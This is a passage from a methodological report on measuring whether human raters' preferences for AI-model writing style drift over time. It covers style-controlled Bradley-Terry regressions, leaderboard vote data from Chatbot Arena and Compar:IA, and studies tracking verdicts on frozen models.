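If the pattern is real, raters may penalise the words most typical of models because they have learned to recognise them. An index that adds up all the words models favour would then mix words that help an answer with words that hurt it. The index's weight in predicting raters' preferences could fall over time simply because raters had learned to recognise more of these words.

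Researchers should separate the style markers that people recognise as signs of AI from those they don't. In each period, they can ask a separate group of people which words and formats make them think of AI. If a marker's weight in raters' preferences falls only after people start to recognise it, raters are probably reacting to the suspicion that AI wrote the text. If the weight of unrecognised markers falls too, raters may be tiring of the style itself. The same test applies to formatting, since a rocket emoji in a heading may now be as widely recognised as "delve".

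### Pairs with a known flaw

Matched pairs show whether raters prefer a style when the answers are otherwise the same. To measure how much accuracy raters would give up for that style, a study can add pairs in which one answer contains a known error.

Wu and Aji did this with 40 general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each, including correct, slightly wrong, badly wrong and ungrammatical ones, in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers then checked and edited the answers by hand. The 377 crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors at 1025 and short correct answers at 970. Under the leaderboard formula, the badly wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. One of these badly wrong answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Twenty experts preferred the correct answers, rating them at 1029 and the wrong ones at 892, though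 they judged only 200 comparisons. The short answers may also have left out useful material, so the result may reflect completeness as well as length.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, separates the two influences better. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each prompt has three correct answers and three flawed ones, written in three styles (concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting). Pairing every correct answer with every flawed one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in some pairs, while in others either the correct or the flawed answer is more elaborate.

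The same design would suit human raters, and it provides the independent measure of quality needed to calculate the ratio of style weight to quality weight. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time when both answers have the same style, and 60% of the time when only the flawed answer has the style being tested. In the choice model, the style then has 0.63 times the weight of the flaw. The table shows how often raters would pick the correct answer after two different changes.

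| | Same style | Flawed answer styled | Correct answer styled | Style weight ÷ weight of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 60% | 86% | 0.63 |
| Noise level halves | 90% | 69% | 97% | 0.63 |
| Style weight rises by half | 75% | 51% | 89% | 0.95 |

At a ratio of 1, style cancels the error and raters split evenly. If the ratio rises, raters may care more about style or notice fewer errors. A study can tell these apart by asking raters, after their last verdict, to mark any mistakes they saw. It should not rely on a separate accuracy score for this. Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved the ratings GPT-4 gave but made no significant difference to those crowd workers gave.

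Flawed pairs take a lot of checking. *RM-Bench* had annotators confirm that each correct answer was correct and that each flawed one contained its error, and only 183 of 519 chat prompts survived. Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes a model made naturally than with mistakes it was told to make. The same may be true of human raters, so some of the flaws should be natural ones.

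### Liking the style or judging the source

A rater who marks down a styled answer may dislike the style or may dislike AI. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* shows how much these reactions can differ. In its pilot, 20 language-processing researchers each compared 20 pairs of passages, with each pair containing an original from a 2022 paper and a version that GPT-3.5 had improved. They favoured the AI versions for clarity (an effect of 0.38 standard deviations) and excitement (0.26). The effects were much smaller for authenticity (0.12) and trustworthiness (0.10), and the trustworthiness effect was not clearly different from zero.

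The negative attitudes to AI writing came from interviews with only five participants, so they may not represent the whole group. Most of the five had tried to guess which passage came from a model. Many of the prompts asked GPT-3.5 to make the text clearer or more coherent. It may have done so, which would explain the clarity result more simply than a taste for model style.

People can also prefer an answer they recognise as artificial. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

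Randomising the stated author separates taste from prejudice better. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each retelling the same trivial story in a different style. They had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each passage. They then randomly assigned 556 people to three groups, and each person judged five pairs, choosing the better example of a given style in each.

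| Labels shown | Share choosing the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True authors | 47.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% |

The text was the same in every group, so the 13.7-point gap between the two labelled groups comes from the labels and estimates the preference for the author. The gap is a small effect by a common standard (Cohen's h of 0.28), but it is several times the two-point change a drift study should be able to detect. The two labelled groups average about 55%, which estimates the preference for the writing and is close to the result without labels.

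The human label named Queneau and the AI label named GPT-4, so part of the gap may reflect Queneau's prestige as a famous writer. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with neutral labels, but they used only language models as judges, so this result cannot rule out a prestige effect in people. Their raters judged how well a passage fitted a literary style, which is different from judging how helpful an answer is.

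For a drift study, raters in each period could see the same stored pairs with randomly assigned labels such as "written by a person" and "written by AI". If the average preference for styled answers stays the same across periods but the gap between the two labels widens, raters have become more hostile to AI without changing their taste in writing. Another group could be told that both answers came from AI, as leaderboard voters already know. If styled answers do better in that group than among raters who see no labels, the unlabelled ratings included a penalty for sounding artificial. Swapped labels work only if raters believe them, so researchers should ask raters at the end who they think wrote each answer, and then tell them the truth.

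### Checks before the first rating

Word lists often pick up topic instead of style. Juzek and Ward's list included "radar", which rose by 2,590% because several abstracts were about radar and the trained model's text stayed on that subject. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), earlier reports used "offer" for companies "offering their services" in bike rental, and students later began to write that summaries "offer valuable perspectives". A simple count of "offer" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

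The best check is to have a model rewrite texts on a fixed set of topics and keep only the words that become more common in the rewrites. When the study of scientific communication did this, general words such as "utilize" mostly passed, while technical terms that had risen with the field, such as "prompt", mostly did not. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) offers another check. It took the 100 words that most clearly rose and then fell in each of nine three-year windows and had a language model sort them into style and topic words. The number of style words jumped in the 2022–2025 window, while the number of topic words changed much less. If the number of topic words in a list jumps as well, the list is probably tracking events.

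Rewrites that add or remove content are a greater danger, because a preference caused by the content is indistinguishable from a style weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a lengthened answer about exercise. The short version says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and an effect on cortisol, and a rater could reasonably want those details. In the study of scientific communication, models often removed references from the passages they improved.

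To catch this, someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should list every claim and instruction in each version, and the researchers should discard pairs whose lists differ. For formatting pairs, a second group can then compare the two versions with all formatting removed. If this group does not split about evenly, the versions still differ in content.

Some features are too rare to estimate from ordinary votes. If 2% of answers contain an emoji, only about 390 of 10,000 random pairs will have one in exactly one answer. The win rate of the emoji answers will then have a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, too wide to detect a two-point change. Researchers can identify these features by counting the pairs that differ on each one before fitting a model. Purpose-built pairs solve the problem because every pair differs on the chosen feature.

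A study can also pool rare words. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) sorted AI-favoured words into a rare group and a common group, and tuned each to separate recent abstracts from older ones. The common group had five words: "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". A preference study can use this method if it tunes the groups on the reference set alone. Tuning them on the ratings would select whichever words happened to gain votes, so chance variation would look like drift.

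## Fitting preference models with style terms for each period

Leaderboards have recorded dated votes since 2023, so the cheapest way to look for rater drift is to reanalyse those votes. The analyst estimates how much style affected votes in each period and checks whether the estimates changed. They can change for several reasons unrelated to raters' taste, and most of the work is ruling those out.

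### The regression

Style control adds measured style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each β is the strength of an AI model, each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. Li and colleagues applied this version to Chatbot Arena in a post first published as *Does style matter?* (2024) by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. For every feature, they take the relative difference already described for length (the gap divided by the total) and divide it by its standard deviation over all votes, so that one unit of z is a typical gap between two answers. With a length weight of 0.249, an answer one typical gap longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56% of the time.

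The approach grew out of automated evaluation. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

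To look for drift, the analyst lets each weight differ by period. The quantity inside σ, which is the log-odds that A wins, becomes

β_A − β_B + (γ₁ + δ₁ₜ)z₁ + (γ₂ + δ₂ₜ)z₂ + …

where δ₁ₜ is the change in the first feature's weight between the first period and period t. Fitting all periods in one regression gives each change its own confidence interval. It is tempting to fit each period separately and note that a weight is significant in one and not in the other, but that doesn't test whether the weight changed.

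### What the model terms absorb

Suppose one AI model is more accurate than its rivals and also uses more bold text. In a regression without strength terms, the weight on bold would include some of the effect of accuracy. With strength terms, β captures whatever is constant about the model, including its accuracy and its usual amount of bold. The style weights are then estimated mostly from variation within each model, such as whether its answers do better when they contain more bold than usual.

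Including strength terms makes a large difference to the estimates. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena, with and without these terms. Without them, a typical gap in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, and a typical gap in sentence length with 23.7% higher odds. With them, the figures fell to 11.0% and 2.3%. Nearly all of the apparent preference for long sentences came from differences between models.

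Strength terms don't account for differences in quality between answers from the same model. If a model's more formatted answers are also its better ones, and that correlation gets stronger from year to year, the style weight rises and produces the false drift described earlier.

How much the regression attributes to β and how much to γ also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could cut short the answers a model was about to get wrong, so that the regression would attribute the poor performance to length. They put a weak penalty on the length weight, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model's strength first. Analysts can choose a different penalty for a trend study but must use the same one for every period.

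Strength terms can hide drift. If a model uses the same amount of bold in every answer and voters come to like bold, the model's β rises instead of the weight of bold. An analyst can prevent this by keeping each frozen model's β constant across periods, so that the weight of bold rises instead. But that weight may then also reflect other changes in the model's appeal, such as those caused by new kinds of prompt.

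Arena's public data offer little opportunity to fit comparable preference models for each period. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) combined two large releases of votes, from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. The first covers 55 AI models and the second covers 52. Together they cover 103, so only four models appear in both.

### Arena's weights in 2024 and 2025

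Arena has published style weights for two dates. The table also shows what happened in 2024 when LMSYS left out length.

| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, without length | April 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

The April 2025 figures come from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. No weight differs from its 2024 value by more than about 0.011, which changes the probability of winning an even contest by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. However, the two regressions contain different features, and neither post reports margins of error. Leaving length out of the 2024 regression more than tripled the weight of lists, so changing which features are included can easily shift a weight more than eight months of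 voting does.

In July 2025, LMArena, as the site was by then called, reported a "fairly stable distribution over time" for its style weights in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The post uses votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, a span of 100 days. Some of its other charts go back to the start of 2024, but the text gives neither values for the style weights nor separate dates for their chart. If that chart covers only the 100 days, it is weak evidence of stability, because a weight rising by 0.05 a year would have risen by only 0.014 in that time.

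LMArena also launched a new interface on 27 May, 40 days into the period, that let visitors continue after a vote. The site then drew two new models and gave both the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Models may copy the layout of the answer they receive, which would shrink the style gap between them. LMArena found that the earlier answer affects results. Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. For its statistics on prompts, LMArena kept only the first vote of each session on the new interface. It doesn't state whether it did the same for the style weights. Anyone repeating the analysis can apply the same filter, because the released data include each vote's position in its session.

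The same post reports that the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category dropped sharply, largely because LMArena had switched to a much stricter language model for sorting prompts into categories. To avoid false trends like this, a study that adjusts for prompt type should sort all its prompts again with a single classifier.

The two releases that Caoui combined, with about 242,000 votes in total, are the obvious data for testing drift between 2024 and 2025. But both the answers and the prompts changed in between. The average number of bold passages in an answer rose from 6 to 18, the number of bullet points rose from 5 to 14.5, and answers doubled in length. Among English prompts, requests for information or practical guidance rose from 43% to 60%, and Caoui finds that formatting adds most to an answer's appeal on those requests. If bold had a weight of 0.30 on them and 0.10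 elsewhere, the average weight would rise from 0.19 to 0.22 even if nobody's taste had changed. Estimating the weights separately for each type of prompt, then averaging them with the same mix of prompts in both years, removes this effect.

### A warning from RSI Arena

In October 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people voted on the results. The agents then received the votes, improved their chatbots and submitted them to a second round of voting. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports style weights from both rounds, with 95% intervals, alongside Arena's 2024 weights.

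| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Between two rounds held within weeks of each other, the weight of bold fell from 0.223 to zero and the weight of length more than doubled. Raters' tastes can hardly have changed that much in so short a time. The increase for lists is therefore not clear evidence of drift, although the weight is seven to nine times the 2024 value and both intervals exclude that value.

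Chance alone could explain the changes between rounds. The first round's weights were estimated from 795 votes and the second's from 1,096, after Huang and colleagues excluded votes that failed their checks and conversations that used web search. If the rounds are treated as independent, the change in bold is −0.23, with an interval of about −0.49 to +0.03, and the interval for length also includes zero. At this level of precision, each round would need roughly 20,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a change worth two percentage points, about twice as many as for a feature that overlaps with no other.

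The sum of the four weights is more stable than the individual weights. It gives the log-odds that an answer wins when it leads by a typical gap on all four features. The sum is 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, which correspond to win rates of 66% and 67%. Raters in both rounds seem to have liked long, formatted answers about equally, and the regression divided the effect differently among the features. The individual weights can therefore be misleading. In the first round, the interval for length includes zero, even though the longer answer won 72% of the time in the wider set of votes.

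On Arena in 2024 the same total was 0.32, a win rate of 58%. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the two settings differ in too many ways to treat it as drift. The first round recruited voters online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, so many of them probably worked on language models. The chatbots were small, and some gave unusually short answers. One had a median answer of 61 tokens in the first round and 508 in the second. When answers differ that much in length, the typical gap in length is large, so a weight per typical gap will be large too.

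### Features that overlap

Compar:IA has enough votes that chance is a minor concern. Zilinskas and colleagues started from 137,293 French votes that picked a winner, covering 116 AI models. The table shows how much a typical gap in each feature raised the odds of winning. Columns further to the right come from regressions with more features.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
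|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an even contest, the three figures for bold correspond to win rates of 56%, 54% and 53%. The last column uses slightly fewer votes. On those votes, the figure for bold is 20.4% when the model includes only the other formatting features, so the fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample. Long answers tend to contain more bold, lists and headings, and the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of whatever accompanies it.

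This is a nuisance in a single year and a serious problem for a trend, because the overlap itself can change. Let bold have a weight of 0.05 and length a weight of 0.25. If the correlation between them is 0.3, a regression with bold alone gives it a weight of about

0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.125

If models later reserve bold for their longest answers and the correlation between bold and length rises to 0.7, the same regression gives bold a weight of 0.225. This is nearly double the earlier weight, even though raters' taste has not changed. Including length in the regression corrects this but makes each weight less precise, and it does not correct for unmeasured features that correlate with bold.

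Loading time is one factor that can vary along with style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat platform where users compare models mid-conversation. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Arena's public data don't include loading times, and the speed of models changes from year to year.

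On Compar:IA, bold raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the vote came after a single question, and by only 7.4% after two or more. Users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make people care less about bold. But the weight of bold could well fall on a site where more votes come late in a conversation. Arena moved in that direction in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March the site had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and on 12 May it began counting those votes. They follow earlier conversation and involve harder prompts and more coding. They also favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, so Arena added a term to its regression for each bias. A regression that measures a style trend across the spring of 2026 needs at least the same terms.

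Compar:IA's votes would also support a direct test of drift. Zilinskas and colleagues pooled all periods, but their published tables give the time, the two models, the outcome and the style measurements for each vote, so an analyst could add period terms without access to the conversations. The site opened to the public in October 2024 and the data run to July 2026, so the test would cover nearly two years. Judging by the width of the published interval for bold, detecting a two-point change takes about 38,000 votes per period, which allows three periods if the votes are spread evenly. Keeping only votes cast after a single question, on pairs that the site chose at random, would be sensible, but these make up 72% of the total and would allow only two periods.

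This approach would still not distinguish a change in taste from a change in who votes, because the data contain no user identifiers. Zilinskas and colleagues repeated their analysis by resampling whole weeks instead of single votes, and the interval for bold widened only slightly, from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. Resampling by week guards against treating one unusual week as typical, but it doesn't test for a trend.

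### When the spread of style changes

Standardising makes features comparable within one period and can make periods incomparable. Suppose a full unit of relative difference in bold text always adds 0.5 to the log-odds. In the first period the relative differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, and the standardised weight is

0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20

Later the models write more alike, the standard deviation falls to 0.20, and the weight is

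0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10

An analyst would report that bold had lost half its influence, although voters respond to a given difference exactly as before.

The spread of relative differences can shrink even if the models stay as far apart in absolute terms. If one answer has 9 bold passages and the other has 3, the relative difference is 0.50. If they have 21 and 15, it is 0.17. These pairs average 6 and 18 bold passages, the same as in Caoui's two periods.

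Using the plain difference in counts, as Compar:IA's study and Scale AI do, has the opposite problem. If voters respond to relative differences, six extra passages count for a third as much in the later pair, and the weight per passage falls. Which unit describes voters better is an empirical question, and the analyst should check that the chosen unit fits the votes in both periods.

Length has a similar problem. On Compar:IA, a typical gap in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. If taste stays constant, the average weight of length should therefore fall as answers grow, although measuring length as a relative difference corrects for some of this. A length weight that stayed flat while answers doubled in length could hide a growing taste for long answers.

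The first remedy is to divide by the first period's standard deviation in every period. In the example above, the weight of bold then stays at 0.20. The second is to compare only pairs whose counts and gaps fall in a range found in both periods.

### When voting gets noisier

As in the model of a single choice, noisier voting shrinks all weights together, which makes raters look less interested in style generally. The table compares this effect with a real fall in the weight of style.

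| | Early period | Later, 25% more noise | Later, style counts 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Strength gap between two frozen models | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Length weight ÷ strength gap | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The last two columns have identical style weights and differ only in the strength gap, so a trend study should report the ratio of each style weight to a strength gap between frozen models. Noise seems not to have been a problem on Arena, at least in 2024. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that the stronger of two frozen models kept winning the same share of decided votes that year.

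When no frozen models are available, researchers can instead use a feature that strongly affects votes but has little to do with model style, such as whether an answer breaks off mid-sentence. If its weight shrinks in the same proportion as the style weights, noise is the likely cause. RSI Arena included a crude check of this kind by mixing in pairs where one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 such checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second, so carelessness doesn't explain why the weight of bold vanished.

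If several placebo features, such as the opening vowel suggested earlier, show significant trends, the intervals are too narrow or something else in the data has changed. Placebo features can't show how noisy the voting is, because their weight should be zero at any level of noise.

### Does style control remove a bias or real quality?

LMSYS introduced style control to separate the substance of an answer from its presentation. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief is based on other evaluations and on what people expect of each company.

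They looked for firmer evidence by comparing the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. If formatting were merely a bias, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to measured ability. For 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with each of six more specialised tests. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were missing from the index. In RSI Arena, which covers only ten chatbots, the correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings also fell slightly, from 0.73 before style control to 0.72 after it.

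Dubois and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the automated judge had rewarded length more than people do. But they compared against human votes that weren't adjusted for style, so the result doesn't show whether people reward length too much.

Formatting is probably part of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. On Compar:IA, higher-rated models also use more formatting, but their ratings come from the same votes, so the formatting itself may have raised them. Style control therefore probably removes some of the effect of quality along with some of the appeal of style alone, in unknown proportions.

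A style weight that partly reflects real quality can still be used to measure drift if the share that reflects quality stays constant. However, newer models may use formatting more skilfully, which would increase that share. Ordinary votes can't rule this out, but a site could do so by having visitors judge the same matched pairs each year.

### A checklist for a trend claim

Anyone who claims from past votes that raters have drifted toward or away from model style should be able to show the following:

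- The analyst saved a dated copy of the votes. Arena has added votes from earlier months after the fact, so a later download may differ.
- One program counted the features in all periods, with the same rules. It should remove computer code first, for example, because comment lines in code can look like headings.
- Each feature's weight uses the spread from the first period throughout, and the report lists the spread in every period.
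- A single regression contains all periods and gives an interval for each change. The interval allows for people who voted many times or, where the data don't identify them, for differences between weeks.
- The result appears for each feature alone, for all features together and for the total weight of the bundle. If only one feature moves and the total doesn't, the regression has probably redistributed the credit.
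- The mix of topics, languages and conversation lengths is the same in each period, and the trend doesn't consist of a jump on the day the site changed its interface or its way of choosing models.
- The weight changed relative to the strength gap between frozen models, and placebo features show no comparable trend.
- The report states the smallest change that the data could have detected, especially if it concludes that nothing changed.
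- The same trend appears on a second site with different visitors.

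## Tracking verdicts on models that have not changed

In past votes, changes in raters' preferences are hard to separate from changes in the answers, because new models keep replacing old ones. Comparing votes over time on the same pair of unchanged models avoids most of this problem. Any change in the verdicts must then come from the raters, the prompts, the website's interface or how companies run the models.

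Chen, Zheng and Zhu applied this method to Chatbot Arena in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026). They asked whether voters had become harder to satisfy. The same method can also be used to test the separate question of whether voters had come to like model style.

### How the study works

The researchers started from a public log of 1.8 million votes and sorted its 129 AI models into three groups. Thirty-three were dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, which companies publish as fixed versions. Another 73 were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They dropped the other 23, which had names like "gemini-pro" that can point to a newer model without notice. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

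A simple average over these votes would be misleading. Suppose voters reject both answers 10% of the time for a strong pair and 30% of the time for a weak pair. If the site moves from showing the pairs equally often to showing the strong one 80% of the time, the overall rejection rate falls from 20% to 14% although no voter has changed. The study therefore gives each pair its own baseline, called a pair fixed effect:

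chance of a "both are bad" vote = pair's baseline + β × months since May 2023

Only changes within a pair can affect β, the monthly trend.

In the study's threshold model, q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and a voter with threshold r rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better.

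### More rejections, same winners

Within the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The standard error is 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The standard error would have been only 0.07 if the researchers had allowed for similarity among votes on the same pair but not for shocks that affected the whole site in a given week, so anyone who repeats the analysis should allow for both.

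The figure of 1.71 mostly describes 2024, because 92% of the votes are from that year. In monthly estimates, the rejection rate was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. The average rise over the whole period was about 1.2 points a month.

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024, so the two periods can be compared without a regression. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, and their combined rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.29 standard deviations to produce this change.

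Rejections rose by about 14 points from January to mid-August 2024. The additional rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, and the share of ties barely moved. The stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes (those that picked a winner) in 2024, and that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for its total change over those months is −1.9 to +1.9 points.

The rejection rate across the whole site hardly changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%). Yet a typical model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from the earlier one. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

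### Prompts, serving and interface

Adjusting for the type and difficulty of prompts, since people may have started to ask harder questions, lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The adjustment uses each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags, which a single language model assigned to all the prompts afterwards. The trend is also positive in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

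The log contains no text, so prompts may have changed in ways that the tags miss. The study estimates that, under a commonly used assumption, unmeasured features of the prompts would need to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. Under a less favourable assumption, the figure is 2.7 times. A frozen model may also handle questions about recent events worse each month as its knowledge goes out of date. This could explain part of the rise, but to explain all of it, answers to nearly one prompt in five would have to go from acceptable to unacceptable.

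How a model is served is harder to check, because a model with a fixed name can still give different answers. In spring 2026, users of the coding tool Claude Code complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default level of reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Developers who used the same models directly saw no change. An instruction like the one on length would especially harm a study of style, because it changes how a supposedly frozen model writes.

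Models with open weights can also change while a company is serving them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway service returned the necessary probabilities.

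Chen, Zheng and Zhu had no such record for 2023 and 2024, so they used answer length as a rough check. Of the 40 models with enough data, only eight kept a stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month, while those from one GPT-4 snapshot shrank by 4.0%. Changes in what people asked may account for some of these shifts.

The trend is smaller among the models with stable length, which might suggest that serving caused part of it. But voters also rejected those models less often to begin with. As a proportion of the average rejection rate, the trend is similar in every group:

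| Votes included | Rise per month, in points | Average rejection rate | Rise ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy English prompts, one question only | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Pairs followed for six months or more | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

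To test whether changes to the voting page affected the trend, the researchers used the public history of the page's code, which recorded 56 changes during the period, 11 of them major. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the major changes, and by the same amount at 36 comparison dates. The trend is 2.61 points a month when measured only between major changes, and 1.03 when measured only between changes of any size. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its size.

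### The same voters and the newcomers

Each voter in the log has an identifier, so the researchers could test whether a change in who was voting explained the rise in rejections. Among the 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each identifier only with itself. They rose by 2.30 points when the researchers also compared only votes on the same pair of models, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Neither comparison would show a rise if it had come entirely from new people replacing old ones.

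Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. When only each identifier's first vote is counted, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. The log has no earlier votes on the site from these voters, so they probably already held the higher standard when they arrived.

Both results depend on identifiers derived from network addresses. Colleagues in one office may share an identifier, so a change in the votes recorded under it can reflect a change in who is voting. Someone who votes from home and then from a café may count as two people, so some apparent newcomers will be experienced voters. These errors could distort the size of both estimates, but they are unlikely to have produced the rise by themselves.

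Seeing strong models in one comparison had no clear effect on how strictly voters judged the next. The researchers could test this because the site chose which models each voter saw. When they compared voters only with themselves, rejections were slightly less common after a strong model. This is consistent with voters' standards rising slowly, but the researchers can't tell from these data what raises them. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

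### Correcting absolute verdicts

The researchers had enough votes to follow eighteen frozen models separately, and rejections rose significantly for seventeen of them. Anyone tracking only one of those seventeen would conclude that it had become worse.

Researchers can correct the trend for one frozen model by subtracting the trend for pairs of other frozen models. Suppose rejections on one model's pairs rise from 15% to 22% over some months, while rejections on frozen pairs that don't involve the model rise by 6 points. The corrected rise is 1 point. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call this re-anchoring. When they applied it to all eighteen models, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

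The result is also good evidence that changes in how the models were served are not the main cause, since separate companies are unlikely to have degraded their models together. Changes in prompts or the interface could still explain it, because they affect all models at once. Re-anchoring removes any shared shift, whatever its cause, which helps a platform keep scores comparable but doesn't help show that raters changed.

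### Why a flat ranking doesn't rule out a change in taste

The study measures rising standards, not a taste for style. Voters in 2024 kept choosing the stronger model at the same rate, but that doesn't show their taste was stable. The stronger model is not always the more heavily styled one, so a growing taste for style would help it in some pairs and hurt it in others.

Suppose the stronger model is the more styled one in 70% of votes and initially wins 66.5% of decisive votes, whether it is more or less styled than its opponent. If the style weight then rises by 0.2 in log-odds for the typical style gap between two models, the stronger model's share rises by 4.3 points where it is more styled and falls by 4.6 points where it is less styled. The overall change is only +1.6 points, which is within the study's interval of ±1.9, so the study could have missed a substantial change in taste.

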